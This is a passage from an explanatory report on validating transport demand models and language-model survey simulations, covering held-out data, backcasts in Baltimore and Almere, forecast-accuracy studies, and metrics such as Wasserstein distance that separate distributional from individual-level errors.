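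Under the same guidance, modellers should not treat the criteria as a target or argue in their reports that a model is fit for its purpose because it meets them. A model may meet them and still be unfit for a particular use, or miss some of them and be good enough. When a model can meet them only by exceeding the limits on changes to the trip table, the Department tells modellers to respect the limits and report a lower standard of validation. The American guide goes further and recommends against pass-fail tests of the "less than five" kind, because they imply too much confidence in both the model and the counts. A count from one or two days is a small sample of the traffic on a road.

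### How counts became a "super test"

Traffic counts are not fully independent of one another. Suppose a modeller reserves 100 counts, 40 of them along one motorway. Many of the same vehicles pass all 40 points, so a model that gets the motorway right passes 40 tests for what is close to a single success. It then needs only 46 of the other 60 to exceed 85%. The same problem affects survey questions. Agents that reproduce a population's trust in government will probably do well on twenty questions about it, and those twenty results are much weaker evidence than twenty results on unrelated subjects.

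The larger problem is that planners often took agreement with the counts to mean that the whole model was valid. In *Proposed Validation and Sensitivity Testing of Denver Region Activity-Based Models*, Kurth, Childress and colleagues write that formal validation of the older four-step models quite often came down to a "super test" of whether the model reproduced traffic volumes and public transport boardings at some reasonable level of aggregation. They add that the informal tests too often consisted of discovering a problem after the model had produced an illogical forecast.

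Modellers validate against traffic counts because counts are plentiful and are compared with the model's final output, which every earlier step affects. MWCOG, the council of governments for the Washington area, also cites a federal rule that regional models used in certain official decisions must be validated against counts from a base year no more than ten years old. But a modeller under pressure to match the counts can change the speed or capacity of individual roads until the model matches, and the American guide reports that some have done so. At a 2008 meeting in Washington, practitioners called standards for matching counts a double-edged sword, especially where construction funds depend on meeting them. They preferred a reasonable match reached by valid methods to a closer one reached by questionable methods.

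Denver's planners responded by setting aside more money to test their new activity-based model, which simulates people's whole days. The budget for validation and sensitivity testing about equalled the cost of the entire update of their existing model. They had also tested the existing model, calibrated to 1997, against travel in 2001.

### Los Angeles habits in Berlin

A modeller can learn much more from held-out data if they measure something different from the calibration data. In *Integrating CEMDAP and MATSim to Increase the Transferability of Transport Demand Models*, Ziemke, Nagel and Bhat (2015) fitted a model of Berlin to traffic counts and then checked it against a travel survey.

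They wanted to build the model without local travel diaries. They used CEMDAP, a program that generates a person's whole day of activities and trips, and kept the coefficients that earlier researchers had estimated for the Los Angeles region. Their commuting data for Berlin treated the whole city, with 3.4 million inhabitants, as a single zone, so they assigned people who worked there to neighbourhoods at random. Repeated runs of CEMDAP gave each simulated adult four possible days with different places of work or study. MATSim then simulated the traffic for a 1% sample of the car-driving population.

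To choose among the possible days, they used a calibration program called Cadyts and 8,304 hourly values from 346 count stations. For each station and hour, Cadyts calculates

(y − q) / σ²,

where y is the count, q is the simulated traffic and σ² is the variance of the count, which is large when the count is unreliable. It adds up these values for every station that a person's plan passes and adds the sum to the plan's score. When a road has too little simulated traffic, plans that use it become more attractive. Ziemke and colleagues point out that the correction behaves like one of the constants in a choice model, except that each person's plan has its own.

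The match to the counts was good. A weighted measure of squared error fell from 219 without Cadyts to 23 with it, and an earlier study had reached 20. The survey was a harder test because Cadyts did not use it.

| | Los Angeles behaviour alone | After fitting to Berlin's counts | Berlin reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car trips a day (millions) | 3.98 | 2.92 | 3.2 |
| Car trips per person | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
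| Average trip distance (km) | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Average trip duration (minutes) | 27.0 | 22.0 | 22.3 |

All four figures moved towards the reference values, which is evidence that the counts improved the model. But the remaining errors are not small. Trips were still 16% too long, and the total went from 24% too high to 9% too low.

The near-perfect match on trip duration is the weakest evidence. Trips averaged 78 minutes with the correct road capacity for a 1% sample, and the researchers doubled that capacity partly because doing so gave plausible durations. They also chose their settings after more than 100 runs. The match on trip purposes is better evidence, because traffic counts contain no information about why people are driving. The model's shares of trips to work, shops and other activities were quite close to the survey's.

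The survey also showed that the simulation had too much traffic at midday, which the counts could not reveal. The counts included lorries and vans, but the simulation contained only residents' own trips. Ziemke and colleagues suspect that the calibration used residents with similar travel patterns to make up for the missing commercial vehicles. In the evening the simulation had too little traffic, possibly because people go out less in the evening in Los Angeles than in Berlin. Cadyts could not correct that because it could only choose among the days that CEMDAP had generated.

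Finally, they kept the chosen plans, switched off the counts and let the drivers find new routes. The error rose from 23 to 54, still far below 219. The model is therefore a reasonable starting point for studying a measure that changes only people's routes. The test could not show how people would change their destinations, departure times or means of transport, because these were fixed.

### What can be held out from language model agents

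Parady (2020), in *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, divides validation into two kinds. Internal validation uses a different sample from the same population. External validation uses data from another time, another place or another method of collection, such as Berlin's counts and survey. Most choice models predict one kind of decision, so this division covers the main ways to hold out data. Researchers can ask a language model agent about any topic, so they can also hold out questions and whole topics.

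| Held out | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adjust the prompt on 500 respondents and test it on 500 others | The right distribution for the same population, questions and period; also individual answers, if the test scores each person |
| Questions | Build twins from 400 of each person's answers and predict 100 others | Prediction of individuals, on questions like the ones already answered |
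| Topics | Build twins without any health questions, then ask about health | Prediction of individuals on a subject that is new to the twin |
| Places | Calibrate in Ohio and test in Texas | The right distribution where the researcher has no data to calibrate with |
| Years | Calibrate on a 2022 survey and test on a 2026 one | The right distribution after conditions have changed |

The same agents can look better or worse depending on how the researcher splits the data. Suppose a table has a row for each of 1,000 people and a column for each of 100 questions. If the researcher hides a random fifth of the cells, the simulation can predict a typical hidden answer using about 80 other answers by that person and about 800 other people's answers to that question. A good score shows that the simulation can fill gaps in a survey. A company selling answers to questions that nobody has asked before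 needs to hide whole columns, along with any columns that ask nearly the same thing. For example, if an agent already has someone's view on gun permits, it is fairly easy to predict their view on background checks.

If a researcher rewrites the prompt to improve the score on the held-out answers, only the score from before the rewriting measures agreement with held-out data. The language model's training data may also include the results for a question or year that is new to the researcher.

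The five splits test whether agents reproduce the effect of an intervention only if conditions changed between the two sets of data. *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) makes this point about travel models. A random hold-out contains more people living under the same conditions, so it tests whether the model describes behaviour under those conditions. To test a predicted response to a change in price or travel time, researchers need data from after the change. The paper suggests using disruptions to the transport system and the randomised trials in which Uber and Lyft vary prices and displayed waiting times.

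To test the claim about interaction, the researcher has to hold out data on something that many people produce together, such as how a rumour spreads or how long a queue gets. Traffic counts partly serve this purpose in transport, because congestion affects the routes people take.

### How often researchers make these checks

Two reviews let us compare practice in transport research and in simulations that use language models. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, examined transport studies that used discrete choice models, which include the logit formula. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, examined simulations in which language model agents interact, which excludes synthetic samples such as Argyle and colleagues'.

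| | Parady and colleagues | Larooij and Törnberg |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 226, published 2014 to 2018 | 35, from a search in March 2025 |
| Most common evidence | 92% report how well the model fits its own data | 22 of 35 rely mainly on subjective assessment |
| Checks against other data | 18.1% report any validation: 14.2% internal, 4% external | About half make some objective comparison with outside evidence |
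| Weakest group | 64.6% draw policy-relevant inferences, far more than validate | 15 of 35 rely only on subjective assessment |

About 41 of the 226 transport papers reported any validation, and about nine tested their model on another time, place or method. These figures are poor for a field with such detailed guidance, but they cover academic papers, not the work of the agencies that follow the guidance.

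The figure of about half for the simulation papers can't be compared directly with the 18.1%. Parady and colleagues counted tests of whether a model generalises to a different sample, while Larooij and Törnberg counted comparisons with human data in general, which a researcher can make after adjusting the prompts to fit. Few of the simulation papers describe anything as strict as a held-out set. One exception gave shopping agents part of real customers' Amazon review histories and used the rest to check the agents' later purchases.

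Subjective assessment took two main forms. In 12 papers, a main method was to ask experts, paid online workers or, in several cases, another language model whether the simulation seemed human. Using a language model as the judge makes the reasoning circular. In 14 papers, a main method was to point out a resemblance to a well-known pattern, such as echo chambers on social media. This is weak evidence, because the language model has probably read about echo chambers. Larooij and Törnberg also found tests that had little to do with a model's purpose. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm changes behaviour, checking how often people share posts would help, but checking that the posts read like human ones does not help much.

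Most of the papers reported a single run, even though the same simulation can come out differently each time. Cost only partly excuses this. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that one run with 100 agents cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model at June 2025 prices and $100 on a stronger one. Testing every combination of settings would take a thousand runs, but repeating one run ten times would have cost about $50 or $1,000, depending on the model.

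Parady argues that researchers need validation even if they want only to understand behaviour, which some give as a reason to skip it. A model can fit its own data closely by picking up accidents of the sample, he argues, and then what the researcher learns from its coefficients is wrong too. In *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model*, allowing for overlap between routes made the model fit the base period better but brought no clear improvement in its predictions.

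## What happened when transport models were tested on another year?

Planners mostly use transport models to look ten or twenty years ahead, and traffic counts held back from the base year can't show how well a model does that. Data from the forecast year would come too late, so modellers can instead run the model for another year that has already happened and compare the result with what people did then. Published tests of this kind are rare. In two well-documented ones, from Baltimore and the Dutch city of Almere, the models had trouble reproducing the changes between years.

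### Backcasts and short-term forecasts

Suppose a model has a base year of 2017. To backcast to 2010, the modeller replaces the 2017 population, jobs, roads and fares with those of 2010 and keeps the model's parameters unchanged. For a short-term forecast, the modeller runs the same model for 2025 and compares its output with counts from that year.

A model's parameters must stay unchanged when it is tested on another year. *Temporal Validation and Sensitivity Testing*, a chapter of the American validation guide, describes agencies that check an old model against new traffic counts about every five years and may adjust it in the process. After an adjustment, a good match to those counts results from calibration and no longer tests the model.

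Backcasts are usually easier to arrange, because collecting a survey and building a model on it takes about three years, and by then there is seldom a later year to test it on. Denver's planners estimated their activity-based model from a 1997 survey, calibrated it to 2005 and ran a backcast to 1997. This was better than no test, but they were testing the model on the same year its behaviour was estimated from.

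Rossi (2016) describes the limits of a backcast in *Making a Model a Good Predictive Tool*, a study for the US Federal Highway Administration. Because most regions grow, a backcast usually tests how travel shrinks as jobs and households shrink, while planners want to know how it grows. One may not be the reverse of the other, since a household that buys a second car when its income rises may keep it when its income falls.

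The roads were also emptier in the past. A common formula multiplies the travel time on an empty road by 1 + 0.15 × (v/c)⁴, where v is the traffic and c is the road's capacity. Traffic at half of capacity adds 1% to the travel time, and traffic at 1.3 times capacity adds 43%. If the right power were 2 instead of 4, the delays would be 4% and 25%. The difference is 3 points on the quiet road and 18 points on the crowded one, so a backcast to a year of quiet roads could hardly show which power is right.

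Inputs for the earlier year can also be a problem, because the modellers may have since redrawn the zones, changed the income bands or extended the region, and nobody can now count traffic that was missed in 2010. A short-term forecast avoids most of these problems. The zones and variables stay the same, the agency can collect missing counts, and travel usually changes in the direction that planners care about. But the forecast needs a base year some way in the past. Seattle's planners could make one because they had a model estimated from a 1999 survey and a new survey of more than 4,000 households from 2006.

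Either test is informative only if something changed between the two years. If people travel the same way in both years, a model will pass even if it does not capture why they travel.

### Baltimore: two models, two years

Rossi tested two successive versions of the Baltimore region's four-step model. Planners had validated the older one against 2000 data and the newer one against 2008 data. He ran each model for both years, so each had one base year and one test year. Both used the same population and job figures for a given year, so any difference between their results for that year came from the models. The table gives each model's estimate of vehicle miles travelled on an average weekday, in millions.

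| | Run for 2000 | Run for 2008 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (base year 2000) | 113.5 | 119.3 | 5.1% |
| Newer model (base year 2008) | 118.8 | 124.6 | 4.9% |

The planners had adjusted only two of these runs to match observed travel, the older model's 113.5 million for 2000 and the newer model's 124.6 million for 2008. Travel grew by about 10% between those two runs, but each model on its own produced only about half that growth.

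Rossi treats the 10% as real growth, although it is the difference between the outputs of two models. The newer model puts nearly 5% more traffic on the roads than the older one in both years, so real growth could have been nearer 5%. The traffic counts support Rossi's figure. The ratio of modelled to counted traffic was almost the same in the two base years, at 0.92 and 0.93, as expected if traffic grew by about as much as the base-year figures. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the 2008 counts came from many more places.

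He offers several explanations for the missing growth and says there is no way to know which is right. One is that the models may have missed some of the workers who travel in from outside the region. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of jobs in the region rose by 18.5% while the population hardly changed, so more workers must have come from outside.

More importantly, he suspects that the planners' adjustments to the older model made up for faults that they later repaired in the newer one. An example with invented numbers shows how this could halve the predicted growth. Suppose that in 2000, residents account for 90 units of real traffic and commuters from outside the region for 10. The model leaves out the outsiders and produces 90, so the modellers scale up the residents' trips until the total reaches 100. By 2008, residents' traffic has grown by 4% and the outsiders' by 60%, so the real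 total is 93.6 + 16 = 109.6. The model applies 4% growth to everything and gives 104. It misses most of the growth because the adjustment replaced the outsiders' traffic with extra residents' trips, which grow more slowly.

A constant in a choice formula can hide a mistake in the same way. Rossi advises adjusting a parameter only in response to a specific fault, and warns that the effects of such adjustments on a forecast are hard to estimate. The planners had not run a backcast when they first built either model, so they had no test on a second year that might have exposed the problem.

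The comparison with traffic counts gave an odd result. The table shows each model's volume-to-count ratio for both years.

| | 2000 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Newer model | 0.97 | 0.93 |

For 2008, the older model's forecast fitted worse than the newer model's base year, as anyone would expect. For 2000, the newer model's backcast fitted better than the model that the planners had validated to that year. Rossi does not count this as a success. The modelled region also includes Washington and three Maryland counties around it, where the model was known to have too little traffic. If that part is too low and the average is still 0.97, the Baltimore part must be too high. With equal traffic in the two parts, for instance, 0.90 around Washington and 1.04 around Baltimore would average 0.97, while 0.84 and 1.00 would average 0.92. The second pair has the worse average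 but is exactly right for Baltimore, the area the planners were responsible for. (These ratios are invented; Rossi infers the cancellation and gives no separate figures for the two parts.)

The second year also showed that neither model could predict a change in the share of a day's travel that falls in the rush hours, because both set that share with fixed factors. The older model put 21.9% of vehicle miles in the morning peak in 2000 and 22.0% in 2008, and the newer model put 23.2% and 23.3% there. The surveys behind these factors were too small to show whether the morning peak had grown. If it had, each model would still have produced the share from its own base year.

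### Scoring the prediction that nothing changes

Public transport is a cleaner test because the region had observed figures for both years. Passengers boarded a bus or train about 333,000 times a day in 2000 and about 296,000 times a day in 2008, a fall of 11%.

| Daily boardings | 2000 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | about 333,000 | about 296,000 |
| Older model | 346,000 (base year) | 342,000 (forecast) |
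| Newer model | 271,000 (backcast) | 303,000 (base year) |

Each model came within 4% of its own base year, but the older model's forecast for 2008 was 15% too high and the newer model's backcast for 2000 was 19% too low. The newer model showed ridership rising by 12% over a period in which it fell. The older model got the direction right, with boardings falling slightly, but only because it predicted that people would change vehicles much less often while making 20% more journeys by public transport. Rossi thinks it improbable that transfers really fell so far. There was a large fare increase in 2003, and he suspects that the models leave out some of what makes people choose public transport.

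Assuming that ridership would not change would have been more accurate than using the model in both directions. A prediction in 2000 that ridership would stay at 333,000 would have been 12.5% too high for 2008, compared with the model's 15% error. Using the 2008 figure of 296,000 to estimate ridership in 2000 would have given a result 11% too low, compared with the model's 19% error.

Forecasters in other fields often express this comparison as a skill score:

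skill = 1 − (model's error / error of the no-change prediction).

A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than assuming no change scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For boardings, the forecast scores −0.23 and the backcast −0.67. For vehicle miles, measured against the other model's base year, both score about 0.5 because the models produced roughly half of the growth. The two models were therefore useful for predicting road traffic, but for bus and train passengers they did worse than assuming no change.

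An error on its own can't show this. The older model's forecast of vehicle miles was only 4% too low, but that is less impressive given that assuming no change would have been 9% too low. Travel habits and public opinion both tend to change slowly, so a model calibrated to recent data starts out close to the right answer. Suppose that 60% of people supported a policy in a 2024 survey and 61% support it in 2026. A synthetic sample that gives 64% is only three points out and would probably impress a client, but the old survey is only one point out. The modeller already has the base-year data, so the no-change prediction takes no extra work and there is little excuse for leaving it out of a validation report.

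### Cincinnati: a second year as a way to find mistakes

Rossi also tried the exercise in Cincinnati, with an older model for 2005 and a newer one for 2010. It was a poor test of prediction because new staff had rebuilt the model so thoroughly that the two versions gave very different results even for the same year. For 2005, the older one had 1.1 million daily boardings on public transport and the newer one had 78,000. The planners thought the newer figures were closer to the truth, though still too low. They also distrusted many of the 2005 traffic counts, and Rossi lacked the resources to match counts to the forecast and backcast runs.

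The exercise did expose a clear error in the older model. The average speed on motorway ramps changed sharply between the base year and the forecast, although demand was fairly stable and no road improvements could explain the change. Rossi's team therefore checked the ramps one by one and found that several had the wrong capacity. The overall traffic figures for the base year had not revealed this. A thorough check of the inputs would also have found the error, but a second run revealed it without anyone having to know where to look.

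### Almere: does a more detailed model age better?

Microsimulations are supposed to predict better than four-step models because they represent the people who make the trips. Mouw (2022) tested this in Almere, near Amsterdam, in *Comparison of an aggregated macroscopic trip-based 4-step model...*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente. He used two models from the Dutch consultancy Goudappel. One was a four-step model, and the other, Octavius, is a microsimulation whose artificial residents make tours (chains of trips that start and end at home). He ran both for 2017 and then for 2010, and compared their output with the Dutch national travel survey.

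The survey reached only 190 Almere residents in 2017, so Mouw pooled the answers from 2014 to 2017 to represent 2017 and those from 2010 to 2013 to represent 2010. The table's first row shows each model's number of trips as a multiple of the survey's. The second row shows the average error in the number of car trips across distance bands.

| | Microsimulation, 2017 | Microsimulation, 2010 | Four-step, 2017 | Four-step, 2010 |
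|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips relative to the survey | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| Average error in car trips | 1,253 | 1,524 | 7,465 | 9,511 |

The microsimulation fitted 2017 far better than the four-step model did. When both models were applied to 2010, the microsimulation's error in car trips grew by 22% and the four-step model's by 27%. The number of trips fell relative to the survey by 15% in one model and 14% in the other. Mouw concludes that the two are about equally stable over time, and that the data do not support the claim that modelling individuals improves predictions of the totals.

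He judges each model by how much its fit changed between the two years, not by its fit in 2010. This is sensible because the four-step model had far too many trips in 2017, so it moved closer to the truth by luck when its total fell relative to the survey. But the microsimulation's error in car trips in 2010 was still only about a sixth of the four-step model's, which matters to anyone who needs the 2010 figures themselves.

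Both models underestimated trips in 2010 for the same reason. The modellers had calibrated them on the pooled survey for 2010 to 2017, so each model used a single set of trip rates for both years. But people reported an average of 2.78 trips a day to or from home in the earlier period and 2.45 in the later one. Because Almere had fewer residents in 2010, the models gave it fewer trips that year than in the later year, while the survey showed more.

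The pooling also means that the test was not fully held out, because the answers Mouw used to judge the 2010 run had already helped to set the parameters. Where he could not find 2010 data for the inputs, he adapted the 2017 figures, for example by assuming a similar mix of household sizes in each zone, and he used an edited version of the 2017 road network. Both shortcuts make the 2010 run more like 2017. The seven-year gap is also shorter than the ten years that the backcasting literature recommends. These compromises are understandable in a six-month project, and Mouw is open about them, but they make the test easier to pass and less able to distinguish between the two models.

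In the few places where the survey results changed, neither model did well. The car's share of shopping trips fell from 57% in the earlier period to 48% in the later one, while cycling rose from 32% to 41%. The microsimulation gave almost the same shares for both years, much as a no-change prediction would. The four-step model matched the car share exactly in 2017 but was 12 points too high in 2010, a larger error than the nine points from assuming no change.

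Mouw thinks the microsimulation may be too rigid, and the way it scores the options supports this. Most of the score for each means of transport comes from a constant and a term that sums up how attractive the reachable destinations are. In his worked example of a woman aged 45 to 65, that term adds between 9.3 and 13.0 to each option's score, while owning two cars adds only 1.7 to the score for driving. Small changes in the population therefore hardly change the choices.

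### What happens in Almere if people give up their cars?

After the backcast, Mouw ran a sensitivity test, in which a modeller changes one input and checks whether the output moves in the right direction and by a plausible amount. He changed car ownership in four zones of Almere. The table shows the car's share of all trips from each zone before and after the change.

| Zone | Car ownership | Car share, microsimulation | Car share, four-step model |
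|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 71% to 61% | 48% to 38% | 53% to 59% |
| 322 | 69% to 62% | 47% to 40% | 46% to 55% |
| 170 | 40% to 81% | 30% to 50% | 21% to 33% |
| 330 | 69% to 87% | 46% to 58% | 45% to 60% |

The microsimulation's results moved in the expected direction every time. In the four-step model, people in the first two zones owned fewer cars but used cars more, mostly in place of cycling.

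The cause is how the four-step model treats people without a car. It sorts trips by whether the traveller has a car available, and uses a separate formula for each group to choose destinations and means of transport. People without a car can still travel as passengers. When car ownership fell, the model moved trips from the formula for people with a car to the one for people without, where getting a lift was apparently more attractive than cycling. In zone 86, the share of passengers in the shopping trips that Mouw examined rose from 43% to 65%. Each formula may describe its own group in the survey reasonably well, but that doesn't show how people's travel changes when they move from one group to the other.

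Part of the increase in car share in zones 86 and 322 may have nothing to do with car ownership. Mouw gave the other zones their 2010 data in these runs, and the four-step model's car share for the whole city also rose by about six points in the ordinary backcast. The switch from driving to riding as a passenger still suggests that his explanation is at least partly right.

These runs show that a planner who used the four-step model to study a scheme for reducing car ownership might conclude that the scheme would put more people in cars. The backcast scores alone would give the planner little reason to prefer one model's predictions to the other's. The problem did not show up in the backcast because conditions in Almere changed little between 2010 and 2017, and because many small changes happened at once and could cancel out.

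A sensitivity test also has a weakness, because nobody has observed the right answer. Dutch research finds that people use cars more when they own more of them, so Mouw could judge whether the microsimulation's response went in the right direction. He could not say whether a ten-point drop in ownership really lowers the car's share by ten points, as the microsimulation predicted for zone 86. The microsimulation moved in the right direction in four zones, but it still did not reproduce the shift in how people travelled to the shops.

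### How forecasts of real projects turned out

The hardest test of a transport model is to compare a forecast made before a road or railway was built with the traffic that followed. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *Inaccuracy in Traffic Forecasts*, examined 210 projects in 14 countries and found that forecasts had not become more accurate over 30 years. According to *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?*, which reports on the same sample, nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by 106% on average. For half of the road projects, actual traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20%.

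The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020) compares forecasts with later counts for about 1,300 road projects in six US states and four European countries. Traffic was about 6% below forecast on average, and the typical error, ignoring its direction, was 17%. For 90% of the projects, traffic was between 38% below and 37% above the forecast. The projects are not a random sample, because they are the ones for which agencies happened to have records.

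Forecast accuracy seems to have improved. The average error was 28% for projects that opened in the 1990s. The National Academies' researchers are cautious about the reason, because newer records include many routine jobs such as resurfacing, and traffic is easier to forecast on a road that already exists.

They also examined six projects closely. For five, they could estimate how the forecast would have changed if the forecasters had known the true values of inputs such as population, employment and fuel prices. The table shows the four with the largest errors.

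| Project | Traffic compared with forecast | After correcting the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |
| Eastown Road Extension, Ohio | −43% | −28% |
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston | −16% | −10% |

In Cynthiana most of the error came from one input, the forecast of traffic entering from outside the area. A forecaster also has to predict population and jobs, which a modeller running a backcast can look up, so a good backcast overstates how accurate a real forecast will be. The Indian Street Bridge is more worrying because the model's base-year validation was reasonable, correcting the inputs barely helped, and the researchers could not explain why the bridge carried 60% less traffic than forecast.

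Traffic also depended on the economy, falling by about 3% for each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year. Given the same forecast, a road that opened in 2010 with unemployment at 9.5% would carry about 15% less traffic than one that opened in 2005 with unemployment at 4.5%. The researchers found that forecasts appear to assume the economy will stay as it was when the forecast was made. Even an elaborate model can therefore include a prediction of no change through its inputs.

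Large errors did not always lead to bad decisions. The forecast implied the right number of lanes in about 95% of cases, too few in about 1%, and too many in about 4%.

The same data allow a large-scale comparison between regional travel models and a simple baseline, which extends the trend in past traffic counts. The models' average error was 16.9%, compared with 22.2% for the baseline. This is evidence that the models are worth having, although the forecasters who used them may have dealt with different kinds of road from those who extended trends.

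These baselines are limited when a planner has to choose between schemes. An unbuilt bridge has no trend to extend, and predicting no change implies that a fare cut or new railway will have no effect. The planner still needs a model, even one that predicts total ridership less accurately than the baseline, but has to show by another test that the model responds correctly to the schemes.

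## Which metrics detect a wrong distribution, and which detect wrong individuals?

After holding back suitable data, a researcher still has to choose a measure of how close the simulated answers are to the real ones. Some measures detect distributional failures, where the simulated answers as a whole have the wrong average, spread, shape or group differences. Others detect individual-level failures, where the simulation does not predict which person gives which answer. A simulation with one kind of failure can score very well on a measure that detects only the other.

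### Ten people and three simulators

Ten people rate a policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and three simulators predict each person's rating. Simulator A gives everybody the middle answer. Simulator B produces the right set of answers but gives four of them to the wrong people. Simulator C puts people in the right order but predicts ratings one point too high for most of them.

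| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Simulator A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulator B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulator C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Five common measures give these results:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
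| Mean error | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Individual accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Correlation across people | undefined | 0 | 0.97 |

The mean error is the simulated average minus the real one. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared digital twins with the people they represent in 19 new studies. They divided the mean error by the standard deviation of the human answers so they could compare questions with different scales. For C that gives 0.8 / 1.41, or 0.57.

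The ratio of standard deviations is the spread of the simulated answers divided by the spread of the real ones. A ratio of 0 means all the simulated people give the same answer, and a ratio above 1 means they disagree more than real people do. Some researchers instead report the ratio of variances, which is the square of this one. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) points out that a simulation with half the human standard deviation has a quarter of the human variance.

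The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the simulated answers have to move to match the real distribution. To correct A, two of the 3s have to move two points to 1, two have to move one point to 2, and so on up the scale. The ten answers move 12 points in total, an average of 1.2. On an ordered scale, the distance is also the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. In C, nobody answers 1, compared with 20% of the real people, and 20% answer 2 or less, compared with 40%. The gap is also 20 percentage points at 3 and at 4, so the four gaps add up to 0.8. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses this measure because most survey answers have an order, and divides it by the largest possible distance, here 4, to get a score between 0 and 1.

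Individual accuracy is 1 − (mean absolute error / range of the scale). A's errors average 1.2 points on a scale with a range of 4, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.2 / 4 = 0.70. The correlation across people measures whether people who gave higher answers also have higher simulated answers. It is undefined for A, whose answers never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

A and B have the same accuracy for opposite reasons. A pollster could use B's answers unadjusted to measure how opinion divides, but A's answers would suggest that the public has no opinions. C is the most accurate of the three, but a poll based on its answers would report 60% support when the real figure is 40%.

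The Wasserstein distance is the smallest mean absolute error that could be achieved by reassigning the same answers among the people. For A and C, the distance equals the error, so all of the error comes from having the wrong set of answers. For B, the distance is 0 and the error is 1.2, so all of the error comes from giving answers to the wrong people.

B's correlation of 0 doesn't reflect that B always gets the strength of an opinion right, since it gives extreme answers only for people with extreme opinions. It gets the direction wrong for four of the eight people who aren't neutral. B matches six of the ten answers exactly, compared with two each for A and C, so a researcher who counted exact matches would rank B far above C.

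### Shuffling the answers

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among people breaks any link between each person and their answer, but leaves the number of 1s, 2s and 3s unchanged. The average, the spread, the Wasserstein distance and every other measure of the overall distribution therefore stay the same.

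A simulation can reproduce the effect of an experimental treatment without matching individuals. If a researcher shuffles the simulated answers among people separately within the treated and untreated groups, both averages stay the same, so the treatment effect does too. Wang and colleagues found a real case close to this. In a classic task on how the framing of a choice changes people's decisions, digital twins produced an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for the people they simulated, but the correlation between twins and people within each condition was 0.003.

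They calculated that correlation after subtracting each condition's average from the answers, because otherwise the treatment effect can inflate it. Suppose that a message raises average support from 2 to 4, that people within each group differ by a standard deviation of 1, and that every twin gives its group's average. Twins and people then correlate at about 0.71 across the whole experiment, even though the twins don't vary at all within each group. That correlation comes entirely from the treatment effect, so it isn't evidence that the twins capture differences between individuals.

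Shuffling can also check measures that appear to assess individual predictions. If a researcher shuffles each simulator's answers among individuals many times and averages the accuracy, B falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and C from 0.80 to 0.60. A stays at 0.70, so none of its accuracy came from matching answers to the right individuals.

Wang and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a simulation that is biased but ranks people in the right order, as C does. If a researcher learns from a few real answers that C scores people about a point too high and subtracts 1 from every score, its accuracy rises to 0.95, whereas no such correction would fix B. For a campaign deciding which of the ten people to telephone, C would be the most useful simulator even without the correction, because the two people it scores lowest are the strongest opponents.

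### Other ways to compare distributions

The average and the spread can both be right when the shape of the distribution is wrong. If a quarter of people answered 1, half answered 3 and a quarter answered 5, the average and standard deviation would be the same as for the ten real people, although nobody would answer 2 or 4. The Wasserstein distance, at 0.4, detects the difference. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found a similar problem when Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted views on vaccine safety. The average prediction was only 0.05 points off and the variance was 91% of the human figure, but the model predicted the same answer for 63% of people.

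Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the real and simulated shares:

TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|,

where p(k) is the share of real people who give answer k and q(k) is the simulated share. It equals the share of simulated answers that would have to change, which is 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, m(k) = (p(k) + q(k)) / 2:

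JS = ½ Σ p(k) log₂(p(k) / m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) log₂(q(k) / m(k)).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no answers in common. It is 0.61 for A, 0 for B and 0.12 for C. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.35 for C. A reader who compares a divergence from one study with a distance from another could wrongly conclude that the second simulation is far worse.

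Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence ignore the order of the answers. Suppose a simulator is right about everyone except the two people who answered 1. If it makes them answer 2, the total variation is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.12. Both figures are the same if it makes them answer 5, which turns the strongest opponents into the strongest supporters. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so it is the better choice for a rating scale. For answers without an order, such as bus, bicycle or car, the Wasserstein distance would depend on how the researcher numbered the options, so total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence is more suitable.

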